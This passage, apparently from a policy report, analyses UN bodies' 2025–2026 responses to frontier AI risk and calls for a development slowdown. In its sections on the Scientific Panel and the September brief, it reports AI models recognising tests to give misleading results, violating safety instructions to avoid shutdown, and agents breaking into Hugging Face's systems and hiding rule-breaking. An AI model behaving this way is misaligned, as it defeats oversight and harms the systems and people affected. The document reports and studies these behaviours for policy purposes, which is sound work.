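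The report went well beyond what Guterres's Advisory Body had recommended in 2024, but it had much less standing. Former presidents of the Assembly have no authority over it, their council is not a UN organ, and no government had to respond to the report. The Assembly's resolution of August 2025 did not provide for a convention on AGI or a study of the proposed agency, although the Scientific Panel does some of the work that the observatory would have done.

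### Four members issue a joint statement

The Council's work on AI in 2025 ended on 31 December, the last day of Slovenia's two-year term, when Denmark, Greece, France and Slovenia published their *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security* (2025). Slovenia had initiated the statement, which most Council members did not sign. In September, Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, had asked for the Secretary-General to brief the Council regularly on AI and had offered to consider "concrete actions" by the Council.

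In the statement, the four recognised AI's potential and the significant risks of using it irresponsibly, and described it as an "enabler" of cyber and information threats. They said its use must comply with international law, including humanitarian and human rights law. They recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace and security and promised to keep AI's implications for this mandate under review. They urged states and others to work together to "anticipate, assess and address emerging risks".

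This is mainly a warning, which is step one. The sentence on international law restates duties that states already have, and the four asked nothing specific of the companies that develop AI. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* says the ambiguity has some value because it lets interested members follow AI's effects on security without first settling whether the Council should govern AI.

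All four signatories belong to the European Union, whose AI Act already regulated the most capable models. The United Kingdom and South Korea, which had convened the meetings of 2023 and September 2025, did not sign the statement, and France was the only permanent member that did.

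## 2026: the Scientific Panel's first findings and the Geneva dialogue

The Scientific Panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. Its 40 members had first met in March, so they wrote the report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). By comparison, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change takes six or seven years over each assessment, which leaves time for extensive review of the drafts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The AI panel called its report preliminary, and the UN (2026) announced that the first comprehensive one would follow in 2027.

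The members come from 37 countries, according to Mila, the Canadian research institute that Bengio founded. The United States, China and Germany have two members each. The Panel reviewed existing research and ran no experiments. Three people from the United Nations University helped with the drafting and answered to the Panel on content. The report represents "a broad consensus". As in Guterres's Advisory Body, no member had to endorse every point.

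### Capabilities, and who has them

The Panel found that AI was improving quickly and that progress might be accelerating. It cited results on three tests, the latest of them from spring 2026:

| Test | Earlier best score | Latest best score |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 questions written to be hard for AI) | 8% | 45%, after 16 months |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 36% in 2023 | About 95% |
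| FrontierMath (mathematical reasoning) | 19% in January 2025 | 88% |

The Panel was particularly interested in AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal using software tools. One study it cited found that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continued, agents would soon finish work that takes programmers days or weeks.

AI also contributes to AI research. On one set of research engineering tasks, agents outperformed human researchers when the task took up to two hours, but succeeded less often when it took eight. The Panel considered the published results "a floor, not a ceiling", because models had since improved. It listed "self-improving agents" among the long-term possibilities. It described them as one stage in the technology's development and did not discuss whether anyone should prevent them, although Guatemala had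 suggested in 2025 that the Security Council consider a red line against AI that improves itself.

The Panel also reported that only a few countries and companies can build frontier AI. The United States hosts 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China hosts 15%. At several steps in the supply of advanced chips, one company has at least 80% of the world market.

The Panel was worried about unequal access and the concentration of political power, but its figures are also useful for designing a compute cap. Together, two governments could regulate about 90% of that computing power, and a few suppliers could withhold chips from a state that refused to comply. The figures also show that a cap without either government would achieve little.

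### Loss of control

The Panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems "are lacking". Companies are giving agents more freedom and less supervision. Evaluators test models before release, but some models can recognise a test and produce misleading results, so a model that passes may behave differently later. AI is also doing more of the work of building the next generation of models. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, and the Panel thought it would also make loss of control more likely, because systems that might eventually outsmart people are harder to control.

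The evidence for this argument is uneven. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid shutdown. These experiments show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use or how much harm it would do. The Panel cites a theoretical paper from 2015 for its claim that control methods remain underdeveloped. It also relies repeatedly on the *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition Bengio led.

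Still, the claim about control is hard to dispute. A critic could refute it by naming a method that works, but Yann LeCun did not name one when he addressed the Security Council in 2024.

The Panel did not estimate how likely loss of control was or when it might happen. It said there are no scientific guarantees that agents will not violate instructions. It also warned that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A Reuters report carried by Business Standard (2026) said more broadly that there were no guarantees AI would not cause catastrophic harm, but agents can violate instructions without causing a catastrophe.

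#### Where the members disagreed

The Panel said its mandate was to document disagreements as well as consensus, and it did so on some subjects. It set out economic forecasts ranging from very small productivity gains to a tenfold rise in output, and noted that experts disagree about how far AI has interfered in elections. In July, however, it presented no opposing view on loss of control, and it named no dissenting members on any subject. Readers therefore cannot tell whether all forty members found the warnings equally convincing or whether some sceptical members accepted the wording as a compromise.

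### Safeguards

The companies that build frontier AI design most of the tests for it, and governments mainly receive the results that companies choose to share. As a result, the Panel concluded, "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill". Some leading developers now restrict the release of models that exceed a risk threshold. This resembles a conditional halt, but on release instead of training. Each company sets its own threshold, and no outsider verifies that the company has kept to it.

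The Panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from binding laws to voluntary codes. It found that their real-world effects were rarely measured and warned that governance could become "symbolic". Governments committed themselves to human oversight in the Global Digital Compact, but nobody has yet turned it into a requirement that an inspector could measure. Adding a human reviewer to every step does not automatically improve the outcome.

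According to the Panel's comparison, developers can do almost nothing about misuse of models that anyone can download, because users can retrain the models and remove their protections. A limit on such models would therefore have to take effect before their release. Developers can do the most to reduce misuse of models that they keep on their own computers, but the Panel rated even this ability as "currently insufficient".

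### Slowing or stopping development

The Panel did not discuss a pause, a moratorium or a compute cap. The lack of research on how well rules work explains this omission better than the Panel's mandate does. The mandate kept it from recommending any of these measures, but it could have compared them with other options, as it did with open and closed models. The Panel plans a later brief on instruments for governing AI and their effectiveness, which may go further.

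The omission affects one of the report's central arguments. The Panel described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act now on poor evidence or wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late. This assumes that AI will keep advancing at the same speed while they decide. If developers slowed down, governments could wait for better evidence with less risk of acting too late. A full account of the dilemma would also consider whether states could arrange and verify a slowdown.

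The Panel came closest to a limit on development at the end of its chapter on agents. It wrote that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting need to take account of who controls an agent, so that societies "do not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". Taken literally, "do not build" would strongly limit development and might cover existing models, since the Panel described some that could help attackers find flaws in critical infrastructure.

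But the measures the Panel named would not stop anyone from building such a system. Liability and incident reporting mostly apply after something has gone wrong, and the Panel did not say what would count as a danger sign or what should happen if one appeared. In the same passage, it wanted standards for evaluating agents to mature "alongside deployment rather than after it", but a conditional halt would require them before deployment. The report therefore combines warnings (step one of the scale of endorsement) with support for safeguards while development continues (step three).

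In June 2026 the US government acted alone to stop the use of two frontier models. The Department of Commerce used its powers over exports to order Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, and lifted the order after 18 days. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, call such interventions reckless and worry that the Panel could encourage more of them by portraying existing laws as unfit for frontier models. The order came before the Panel's report, so it isn't evidence of the Panel's influence, but it shows how quickly a state can act against a company within its jurisdiction. The order limited only use, because disabling a model does not prevent its developer from training another.

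### The dispute over the Panel's independence

Tucker and four colleagues published their criticism a week after the report, arguing that the Panel had not established its independence from governments or industry. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the Advisory Body that proposed such a panel, so the criticism did not come from opponents of the idea.

They pointed out that member states appoint the Panel's members and that the Panel reports on a political timetable it does not control. They also asked whether governments filter its findings, as they do with the summaries of climate reports. The Panel's report and the 2025 resolution answer much of this. Governments do not approve the text, and the Panel states that it had "full discretion" over what to include. Each member has also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source.

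The critics have a stronger case on money and private interests. The General Assembly gave the Panel no new funds. The report acknowledges support from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology industry, but does not state how much each gave or on what conditions. It also omits members' declarations of interests, although the resolution requires members to disclose their interests.

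Tucker and colleagues proposed several remedies:

- The Panel should publish its method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and settling disagreements, and should present minority views.
- It should publish records of its deliberations and its responses to outside experts.
- It should publish every member's interests and every donor's contribution. A standing committee should rule on conflicts, and members with a conflict should withdraw from the relevant work.
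- Donors should pay into a common pool, and a firewall should separate the scientists from the UN office that serves as their secretariat.

Some of this goes beyond normal practice. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. The critics argue that a panel that warns about concentrated power should meet the higher standard.

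They also objected that the Panel criticised companies for testing their own products and then relied on evidence from those companies or people close to them. This is a fair point, although there may be little other evidence about many frontier models.

Their complaint that the report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk at the expense of everyday harms is less convincing. One of its eight main findings is chiefly about agents and control, while others cover unequal access, neglected languages, disinformation, and human and children's rights. Two later articles read the report very differently. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, thought the report obscured the people behind the technology, but approved of a line that blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration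 But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, directed his criticism at the UN's plans.

The dispute grew in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

Such ties do not prove that a donor influenced any finding, and Tucker and colleagues said they had no evidence of capture. It is unclear which way a donor with a stake in AI would push. An investor might want the Panel to play down risks that could lead to regulation, or to emphasise how powerful the products are. But if the Panel ever reports that a moratorium is necessary, or unnecessary, governments and companies that dislike the finding can easily use these ties to discredit it.

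### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Stokel-Walker, it drew more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. UN News (2026) described their task as working out how to regulate a technology evolving faster than the rules meant to contain it.

The Dialogue's clearest achievement is the number of countries that took part. In 2024 the Advisory Body found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, so only about 75 belonged to any. More than 80 of the delegations in Geneva must therefore have come from countries that those initiatives had left out. This gives the Dialogue a good claim to represent the world, but hardly any of those countries has a frontier developer to restrain.

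When Guterres presented the Panel's report the week before, he told reporters, "We can no longer say we did not know", according to UN News (2026). He warned that the more AI advanced without shared rules, the less say governments and people would have in the outcome, and he urged governments, "do not wait."

He called for faster rules but did not specify what they should contain. A government could respond with a ban on deepfakes, a testing standard or a compute cap. Under this scale's test for vague wording, the appeal belongs at step three at most. He also drew a firmer conclusion from the evidence than the Panel could, because its mandate does not allow it to tell governments to act.

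The meeting could not have adopted a limit on AI development. Its only planned outcome was a summary by the co-chairs, which would not bind any state, however strongly it was worded on frontier AI.

Alongside the talks, the UN's telecommunications agency launched a commission on AI with more than 40 founding members, including people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. At its first meeting, the commission called for action on trust, access and practical uses of AI. France, Spain and UNICEF also formed a coalition on children's safety at a recent dialogue. Oweke cites the coalition as a way for states to act without waiting for all the others.

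### The September brief on AI agents

On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued an unedited version of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief examined an incident in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel drew on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the evaluation group METR and wider research.

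Bengio said researchers had long warned that loss of control could result from the combination of a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three "came together in a real system, not a laboratory" that summer, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). This was new evidence because the July report had based its warnings about control mainly on experiments.

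The Panel's immediate lesson from the incident was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities. It was more concerned that today's training methods can produce agents that pursue their own aims, break safety rules they understand and hide having done so. It added that people's success in stopping this incident does not show that they will keep control of more capable agents.

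As in July, the Panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It did acknowledge the disagreement it had left out of the first report. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes the Panel's statement that some experts consider human extinction or marginalisation plausible and others dismiss them as highly unlikely.

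#### What the brief implies for a pause

The Panel reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power, medicine and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers, without recommending any. It highlighted incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards, all of which are step-three measures. Neither the Panel's summary nor its press release mentions a pause or a compute cap. Yet aviation and nuclear regulators can also refuse permission, and a similar power over training runs would amount to a conditional halt.

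If loss of control requires all three of Bengio's conditions, preventing any one of them would be enough to avoid it. Better training methods could address the goal, better security could address the environment, and a limit on development would address the capability. Panel member Qinghua Lu asked for assurance covering "both the AI itself and the system around it", which deals with the goal and the environment.

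The UN's press release adds that the problem "is not only a question of speed", because safeguards designed today may fail once agents can understand them and plan around them. This weakens the case for a fixed-length pause. Six more months would help engineers finish a safeguard they know how to build, but might not produce one that works against an agent trying to defeat it. A moratorium that lasted until developers demonstrated such a safeguard would avoid this difficulty, though nobody could predict when it would end.

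The Panel also said that AI safety may be becoming a question of "collective security" as well as of how companies are run, because a local failure could spread across borders. The Security Council is responsible for collective security, and Bengio attended its meeting on AI two days later.

#### Misalignment or negligence

Tucker and colleagues rejected the brief's emphasis. They argued that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do and that the company was at fault. They objected to describing software with words such as "willingly", and said the Panel had drawn attention away from corporate liability by treating the incident as a technical mystery. Companies could be held liable without settling the dispute about extinction.

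When training rewards an agent for harmful shortcuts, researchers call the result misalignment, and a lawyer might call it negligence. Both descriptions can be true, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. The immediate lesson the Panel drew was about neglected security. It also discussed liability, but noted that courts would struggle to decide what caused a loss and what counted as reasonable care.

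The two descriptions lead to different rules. If ordinary negligence explains the incident, governments can enforce the law and let development continue. If nobody yet knows how to train agents that reliably follow instructions, even a careful company might lose control of one. Compensation would then be a poor remedy because, as the Panel pointed out, the losses could be too large for a single firm to cover.

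### Oweke's forecast

By September the heads of several leading AI companies had said they supported a slower pace. Tony Oweke, the former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that their support created political momentum, but that at the UN "it isn't likely to change anything materially, at least in the short run". Oweke had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI and helped to secure both new bodies.

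Oweke's main argument was that the UN had already settled its structure for AI and would not review it until 2027 or 2028. That alone does not rule out a limit, because any state can propose a General Assembly resolution at any time, as Oweke acknowledged and as Russia did that autumn. But the Assembly can only recommend a limit, and the Security Council could impose one only if neither the United States nor China vetoed it. His forecast is therefore sound, but more because of UN bodies' limited powers than because of the review schedule.

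The American position could change faster than the UN's structure. That position reversed between December 2024 and September 2025, and the order against Anthropic shows that the US government will sometimes stop a company's models. Oweke expected AI companies to become more involved with the UN. He complained that they had asked governments to unite on AI safety but had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed it.

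The UN could still be useful before then. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, who attended the Geneva meeting, wants the UN to concentrate on problems that national rules cannot solve, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. This would not slow any developer down, but a conditional halt depends on somebody noticing the danger sign that would trigger it, and the Panel found in September that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

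## How Guterres and the UN human rights chief answered calls for a slowdown in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in developing more powerful AI models, according to Sputnik's *Guterres Names AI Control-Loss Among Current Existential Threats Facing Humanity* (2026). In an essay he asked developers to "pace the frontier", which Stokel-Walker explains as slowing down until safety work and independent oversight can catch up. He wanted leading companies and governments to coordinate the slowdown. His proposal comes closest to step four of the scale of endorsement, because a commitment to go slower while a safeguard is missing is a form of conditional halt.

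Within days Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they backed the idea, though they did not help work out the details. Mark Zuckerberg distanced Meta from it on 16 September, saying every AI company has to ensure its own technology is safe. That week President Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a hoax" and efforts to limit the technology part of a "sick conspiracy", according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026).

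Most of the companies that wanted to slow down were American, and the US government, which was best placed to make them all do so, rejected their reason for slowing down.

### The press conference of 16 September

Guterres met reporters in New York four days after Amodei's appeal and six days before world leaders gathered for the General Assembly. He spent nearly half of his prepared remarks on AI, according to *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), a UN News article republished by Global Issues. He named "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities.

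In 2023 he had mostly attributed the word "existential" to AI's creators, but this time he used it himself. He seems to have meant the gravest threats in general, not only extinction, because the list included inequality, which can wreck a society but which few people expect to wipe out humanity. "Runaway" is more informative because it points to loss of control.

The fullest quotations from his remarks are in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His argument ran roughly as follows:

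1. A growing number of the people who build AI warn that its development "is racing ahead of our understanding of the risks". The world cannot afford to ignore them.
2. A government's first responsibility is to protect its citizens, including from AI, so each government must act.
3. AI and its risks cross borders, so governments must also coordinate.
4. Voluntary pauses that are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied will not address the problem.
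5. If AI development should slow when the risks become too great, this will take "more than good intentions".
6. Countries therefore need guardrails, and a shared understanding of when more powerful systems require "stronger safeguards, or additional measures".

Guterres asked little of governments when he said they should not ignore the warnings. Even someone who doubts the motives of company heads could agree that governments should look into a danger that so many of the people closest to the technology describe. Those motives may be mixed, since a leading company might gain from a slowdown that kept its rivals behind.

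The need for global coordination is controversial. The United States had told the Security Council a year earlier that it totally rejected centralised international control of AI. A government can hold that view and still accept a duty to protect its own citizens.

#### Why an isolated pause might fail

Guterres's claim about voluntary pauses needs the most support, and a simple example gives some. Suppose five companies are about equally advanced and each trains a new generation of models every six months. If two of them stop for six months, the other three will still train another generation. If those models are dangerous, the pause will not have prevented the danger. The two companies that stopped will probably also lose customers, which gives them a reason to resume early.

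Secrecy makes a pause harder to maintain. If nobody can check who is training what, each company may suspect the others of continuing in private, and if one resumes training because of that suspicion, the pause ends for everyone.

However, the example assumes that the companies are equally advanced. If the two that stop are a year ahead of the rest, the most capable systems will not improve during those six months, and safety researchers gain that time. A pause by a few developers can therefore do some good if they are the leading ones. A voluntary pause can also be verified, because companies could invite auditors into their data centres without waiting for a law. Guterres was right about pauses that have all three of the defects he listed, but the companies that backed Amodei could have fixed at least one of those defects on their own.

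#### The case that he rejected a pause

One can read Guterres's remarks as a polite refusal. He said that some of those raising the alarm wanted a pause and many wanted guardrails, and then he asked for guardrails. When a reporter asked him about a pause in 2023, he doubted that it would "solve the problem". He did not ask any company to stop training a model at either press conference.

His exact words make it hard to read him as opposing every pause. If he had, he would have had no reason to specify isolated, unverifiable and uneven ones. UN News, the organisation's own news service, reported him as saying that voluntary pauses will not work *if* they are isolated. This implies that some voluntary pauses might not be isolated, which counts against the objection that he was describing all of them.

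He also went straight on to discuss how a slowdown could succeed, telling reporters, "If we believe AI development should slow when risks become too great ..." He would have had little reason to add this if he thought slowing down was a bad idea.

Guterres's criticisms also don't apply very well to Amodei's proposal, which already included coordination, governments and independent oversight. He was more likely warning that the company heads' support would achieve little unless somebody turned it into an arrangement others could check.

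#### The case that he endorsed a conditional halt

The same sentence also supports a more ambitious reading. A conditional halt needs a trigger and a consequence, and Guterres mentioned both when he said that development would slow when risks became too great. He also wanted countries to work out when "increasingly powerful systems" would need additional measures, a threshold that depends on a system's power rather than its purpose. A pause that answered his three criticisms would be coordinated, verifiable and evenly applied. On this reading, he was describing the only kind of slowdown worth having and asking governments to arrange it.

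That goes beyond what Guterres said. The claim that isolated pauses fail does not imply that coordinated ones succeed, or that anyone should attempt one. He also used "if" when he raised the idea of slowing down.

Guterres also did not say how great a risk would be too great, who would judge it, or how much development should slow. "Additional measures" could mean a halt to training or an extra report to a regulator. A company could agree with all of his remarks and continue with its next training run. Under the scale's test for vague wording, his remarks therefore belong at step three, safeguards while development continues.

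Guterres's remarks in September 2026 are still closer to step four than his 2023 and 2025 speeches to the Security Council, in which he did not discuss slowing development. His objection to a pause had also become more useful. In 2023 he complained that everything goes on as before after a pause, which gives governments little idea of what to do differently. In 2026 he objected to isolation, secrecy and unevenness, which negotiators could try to correct.

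### What he told reporters

Guterres told reporters that, as a first step, he wanted the countries with the most advanced AI to contact one another, share what they knew and agree on some common guardrails. He said this would avoid a race to the bottom that could one day lead to "a gigantic disaster at global level". He did not name the countries, but they almost certainly included the United States and China. He acknowledged that geopolitical divisions might get in the way.

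A reporter then asked whether the following week, with so many leaders in New York, would be the perfect time for a summit on AI. Guterres replied that there was not enough time to prepare one. He thought "a serious international summit" would make full sense "at the right moment", and considered it essential to involve everybody, including companies, scientists and civil society as well as governments.

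These two answers imply different approaches. A few leading countries could agree on guardrails fairly quickly, and the United States and China alone host most of the computing power that the guardrails would need to cover. A meeting of 193 states and hundreds of other participants would take much longer and give every opponent a chance to object. But countries left out of a deal between the two powers might see it as a way to keep the technology from them.

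Guterres could have reconciled the answers by proposing that the leading countries negotiate first and bring the result to a summit, but he did not say which should come first. The UN News article adds to the difficulty by describing "isolated" pauses as ones limited to only a few countries. Taken literally, that would include a pause by the United States and China alone, even though Guterres wanted those countries to start talking. The paraphrase is probably too broad, because a pause that covered nearly every frontier developer would be isolated only in a diplomatic sense.

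Guterres, who had fifteen weeks left in office, did not suggest a date for the summit. He promised only that the UN would "continue to explore practical ideas and approaches" in the days ahead.

Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the UN's International Telecommunication Union, gave a more technical answer that week, arguing that standards can turn broad commitments on AI safety into practical requirements, Stokel-Walker reported. A standard could, for example, specify how to test whether a model resists being shut down. That would help governments define what would trigger a conditional halt, but a standard alone would not require anyone to stop.

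### The General Assembly speech of 22 September

In his last address to the General Assembly, Guterres again raised the speed of AI development, calling AI a new and highly concentrated form of power that was "advancing at extraordinary speed" (Moyo, 2026, *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*). He reminded leaders that he had warned almost a decade earlier that AI could disrupt jobs, security and societies.

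Guterres told them that "the danger is not technology" but "technology without accountability" and "capability without oversight". This view supports supervision more than a halt. Someone who wants a moratorium might object that if nobody knows how to control a sufficiently capable system, it is dangerous even when its developer is accountable and overseen.

He made several requests of governments, which Geo News' *UN chief calls for AI curbs, end to wars* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes at greatest length:

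- The countries leading in AI should share information on new safety risks, cooperate on testing and evaluation, and work towards common safeguards.
- Leaders should "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI" and the additional safeguards that the risks require.
- They should work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with "credible and independent oversight".

He also asked that companies not test unregulated AI systems on children and that nobody surrender life-and-death decisions to machines.

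#### What "responsible pacing" asked for

The word "pacing" echoed Amodei's essay. Pacing concerns how fast AI develops, whatever people use it for, so what Guterres asked for could in principle become a limit on development. In 2023 he had discussed a pause only because a reporter brought it up, but this time he raised the subject himself, in front of the governments that could act on it.

But he asked leaders to advance the *conditions* for pacing AI, rather than to pace it. Those conditions might include trust between governments, agreed tests and a way to verify compliance, and a government could work on all of these for years while its companies trained larger models. "Responsible pacing" also does not necessarily mean slowing down, since a company could call its present speed responsible and cite its safety team as evidence.

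Guterres may have chosen this wording deliberately. Trump had just called efforts to limit AI part of a conspiracy, and an outright request to slow down would have invited a public refusal from the United States, which has the most frontier developers. But the wording left nobody able to tell whether a government had done what Guterres asked.

The speech partly addressed the faults he had found in voluntary pauses. The table compares the remedy for each fault with his requests on 16 and 22 September.

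| Fault in a voluntary pause | What would correct it | What Guterres requested |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | An agreement that includes at least the United States and China | Contact and common guardrails between the leading countries |
| Unverifiable | Outside checks on what developers are training | Independent oversight of a risk framework, with no mention of inspections |
| Unevenly applied | The same limit for every frontier developer | Common safeguards, with no mention of a limit |

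Each of his requests was a first step towards the correction. Together, they would create an institution that might one day supervise a slowdown, but they would not start one, so they stay at step three. Independent oversight would also cost money, and the United States had recently cut its funding to the UN and left several of its agencies.

#### The comparison with the Cold War

Guterres compared AI to nuclear weapons during the Cold War, when rival powers set up ways to reduce misunderstandings, manage escalation and prevent catastrophe. He said AI demanded "the same clarity of purpose and sense of urgency".

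In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline between their capitals so that their leaders could reach each other in a crisis, but it did not restrict either side's weapons. In 1972 they agreed to freeze the number of their launchers for long-range missiles for five years, and each side checked the other's compliance mainly by satellite. The freeze is a much better precedent for slowing AI than the hotline, because it was a verified halt between two governments that deeply distrusted each other. Verifying an AI slowdown would be difficult, however, because satellites cannot monitor AI training as they monitored missile silos.

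As Moyo reports the speech, Guterres had the first kind of arrangement in mind, and so did the two governments concerned. On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI safety problems. It would cover AI incidents that affect national security, and Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, were to consider it at their summit that week. The mechanism resembles the hotline and would meet part of Guterres's request for shared safety information, but a government could report every incident and still let its companies develop AI as fast as they liked. The proposal came out of bilateral talks, not the UN, and Xi did not attend the General Assembly.

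#### Trump's speech on the same day

Trump also addressed the Assembly that day. He preferred the term "superintelligence" because he thought "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. He said "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States would encourage the technology's development while monitoring potential risks.

A government that sees AI as a race with one winner has a strong reason to refuse a pause, since any delay might let a rival finish first. The same belief could also lead it to accept a pause that binds its rival equally, particularly if it fears losing. Guterres's emphasis on verification and equal treatment was suited to persuading such a government. But this would work only if the government also believed that the winner might lose control of its AI, and Trump had called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax.

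Other leaders were more receptive. People's Daily Online's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that speakers on the opening day of the debate wanted stronger international safeguards and oversight, balanced against innovation and security. Guterres had requested broadly the same thing.

### Türk's "cast-iron guarantees"

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the 47-member Human Rights Council in September that he shared AI industry insiders' worry that the technology "could pose an existential risk to humanity". It was his first speech to the council since July, when he won a second four-year term despite opposition from Russia and the United States. GDN Online reports that he demanded "cast-iron guarantees" that AI would be safe and secure, and called for an all-out effort to establish them "before it is too late".

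Türk did not explain what the existential risk was. A spokesperson for his office later said that failures in powerful AI systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. She cited the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and said it suggested that frontier capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards. The disruption she described could be very serious, but it is milder than the existential risk in Türk's speech, because a society can usually recover from a power cut or even a corrupted election.

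#### Whether development should wait for the guarantees

As far as GDN Online's account of the speech shows, Türk did not ask developers to wait. His words "before it is too late" give governments a reason to hurry, but if the guarantees took ten years, a company could keep training more capable models the whole time without going against anything he had asked for.

In 2021 Türk's predecessor, Michelle Bachelet, asked governments to suspend the sale and use of high-risk AI systems "unless and until adequate safeguards" were in place. Türk set a much higher standard, but he did not say what should happen if it was not met.

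If he had attached her consequence to his demand for cast-iron guarantees, he would have been asking for a very long moratorium. The Scientific Panel had reported in July that there were no scientific guarantees that AI agents would not violate their instructions, so no frontier developer could have met his demand in 2026 if he meant it literally. Politicians often promise cast-iron guarantees that turn out to be weaker, and he may have meant his demand as a call for much stronger safeguards.

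#### Red lines and supply chains

Türk also asked for red lines, which could have supplied the missing consequence. He said that, "at a minimum", the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains should "come together around agreed red lines". He did not suggest what these should be, so limits on use alone could have satisfied him. His speech therefore belongs at step three, including its existential warning, which was unusually direct for a UN official.

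Türk was more specific about countries than about red lines. Guterres had referred to the countries with the highest AI capacity. Türk added those that supply them, which would presumably include Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, and the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines that print them. These places have few frontier developers, but they could withhold equipment from a country that crossed an agreed line. Such a group would be better able to enforce a limit on development than either the Human Rights Council or the two leading powers acting alone.

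Türk said, without naming anyone, that a handful of men held "almost unlimited power over AI", and he pledged to press AI companies to reduce the risks. He cannot compel them to do so, though pressure from his office might embarrass a company that sells to the public. Several of the men he presumably meant had just asked governments to help them slow down, so in their case it would be more useful to press the governments that had not agreed.

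### The change of Secretary-General

Guterres will leave office on 31 December 2026 with his main requests on AI unmet. The summit has no date, and the risk framework and its independent overseer do not exist. His successor is due to take over the next day.

Guterres's successor was still unknown in early December. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, so any of the Council's five permanent members can block a candidate. *Why the world is still waiting for its next UN secretary-general* (Kossaify, 2026) reported in mid-November that eight straw polls had failed to produce a consensus. Two more polls followed within two weeks, and on 4 December the Council was still considering eight candidates, according to an Associated Press report in Arab News.

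The Greek news site Enikos reported on 1 December that Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the tenth poll with eleven votes for and four against. Lana Nusseibeh and Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett tied for second place. Eleven votes would normally be enough, unless one of the four against came from a permanent member determined to veto her.

#### What the candidates have said about AI

Governments nominate the candidates, who publish a vision statement and answer member states' questions in a webcast meeting, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. Two of the eight answered questions in August, and both mentioned AI among many promises. Olara Otunnu of Uganda wanted to harness its "unprecedented opportunities". Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian diplomat nominated by Tonga, promised to safeguard human dignity in the age of AI. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly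 holds dialogues with candidates for next secretary-general* (2026) reports nothing from either about the pace of development. A-Baki's promise might lead to limits on how AI is used, but it gives little idea of how she would respond to a proposal for a pause.

Grynspan's record is mostly in economics. She became head of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, in 2021, and its 2025 technology report was about spreading the benefits of AI to developing countries. That suggests she wants wider access to AI, as most member states do, but it doesn't indicate whether she would support a limit on frontier AI.

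The selection process does not encourage candidates to be more specific. Calling for a verified slowdown would risk an American veto, given Trump's views, and dismissing the danger might lose a candidate the support of governments that had just asked for stronger safeguards. A candidate's silence before the appointment is therefore a poor predictor of what he or she will do afterwards.

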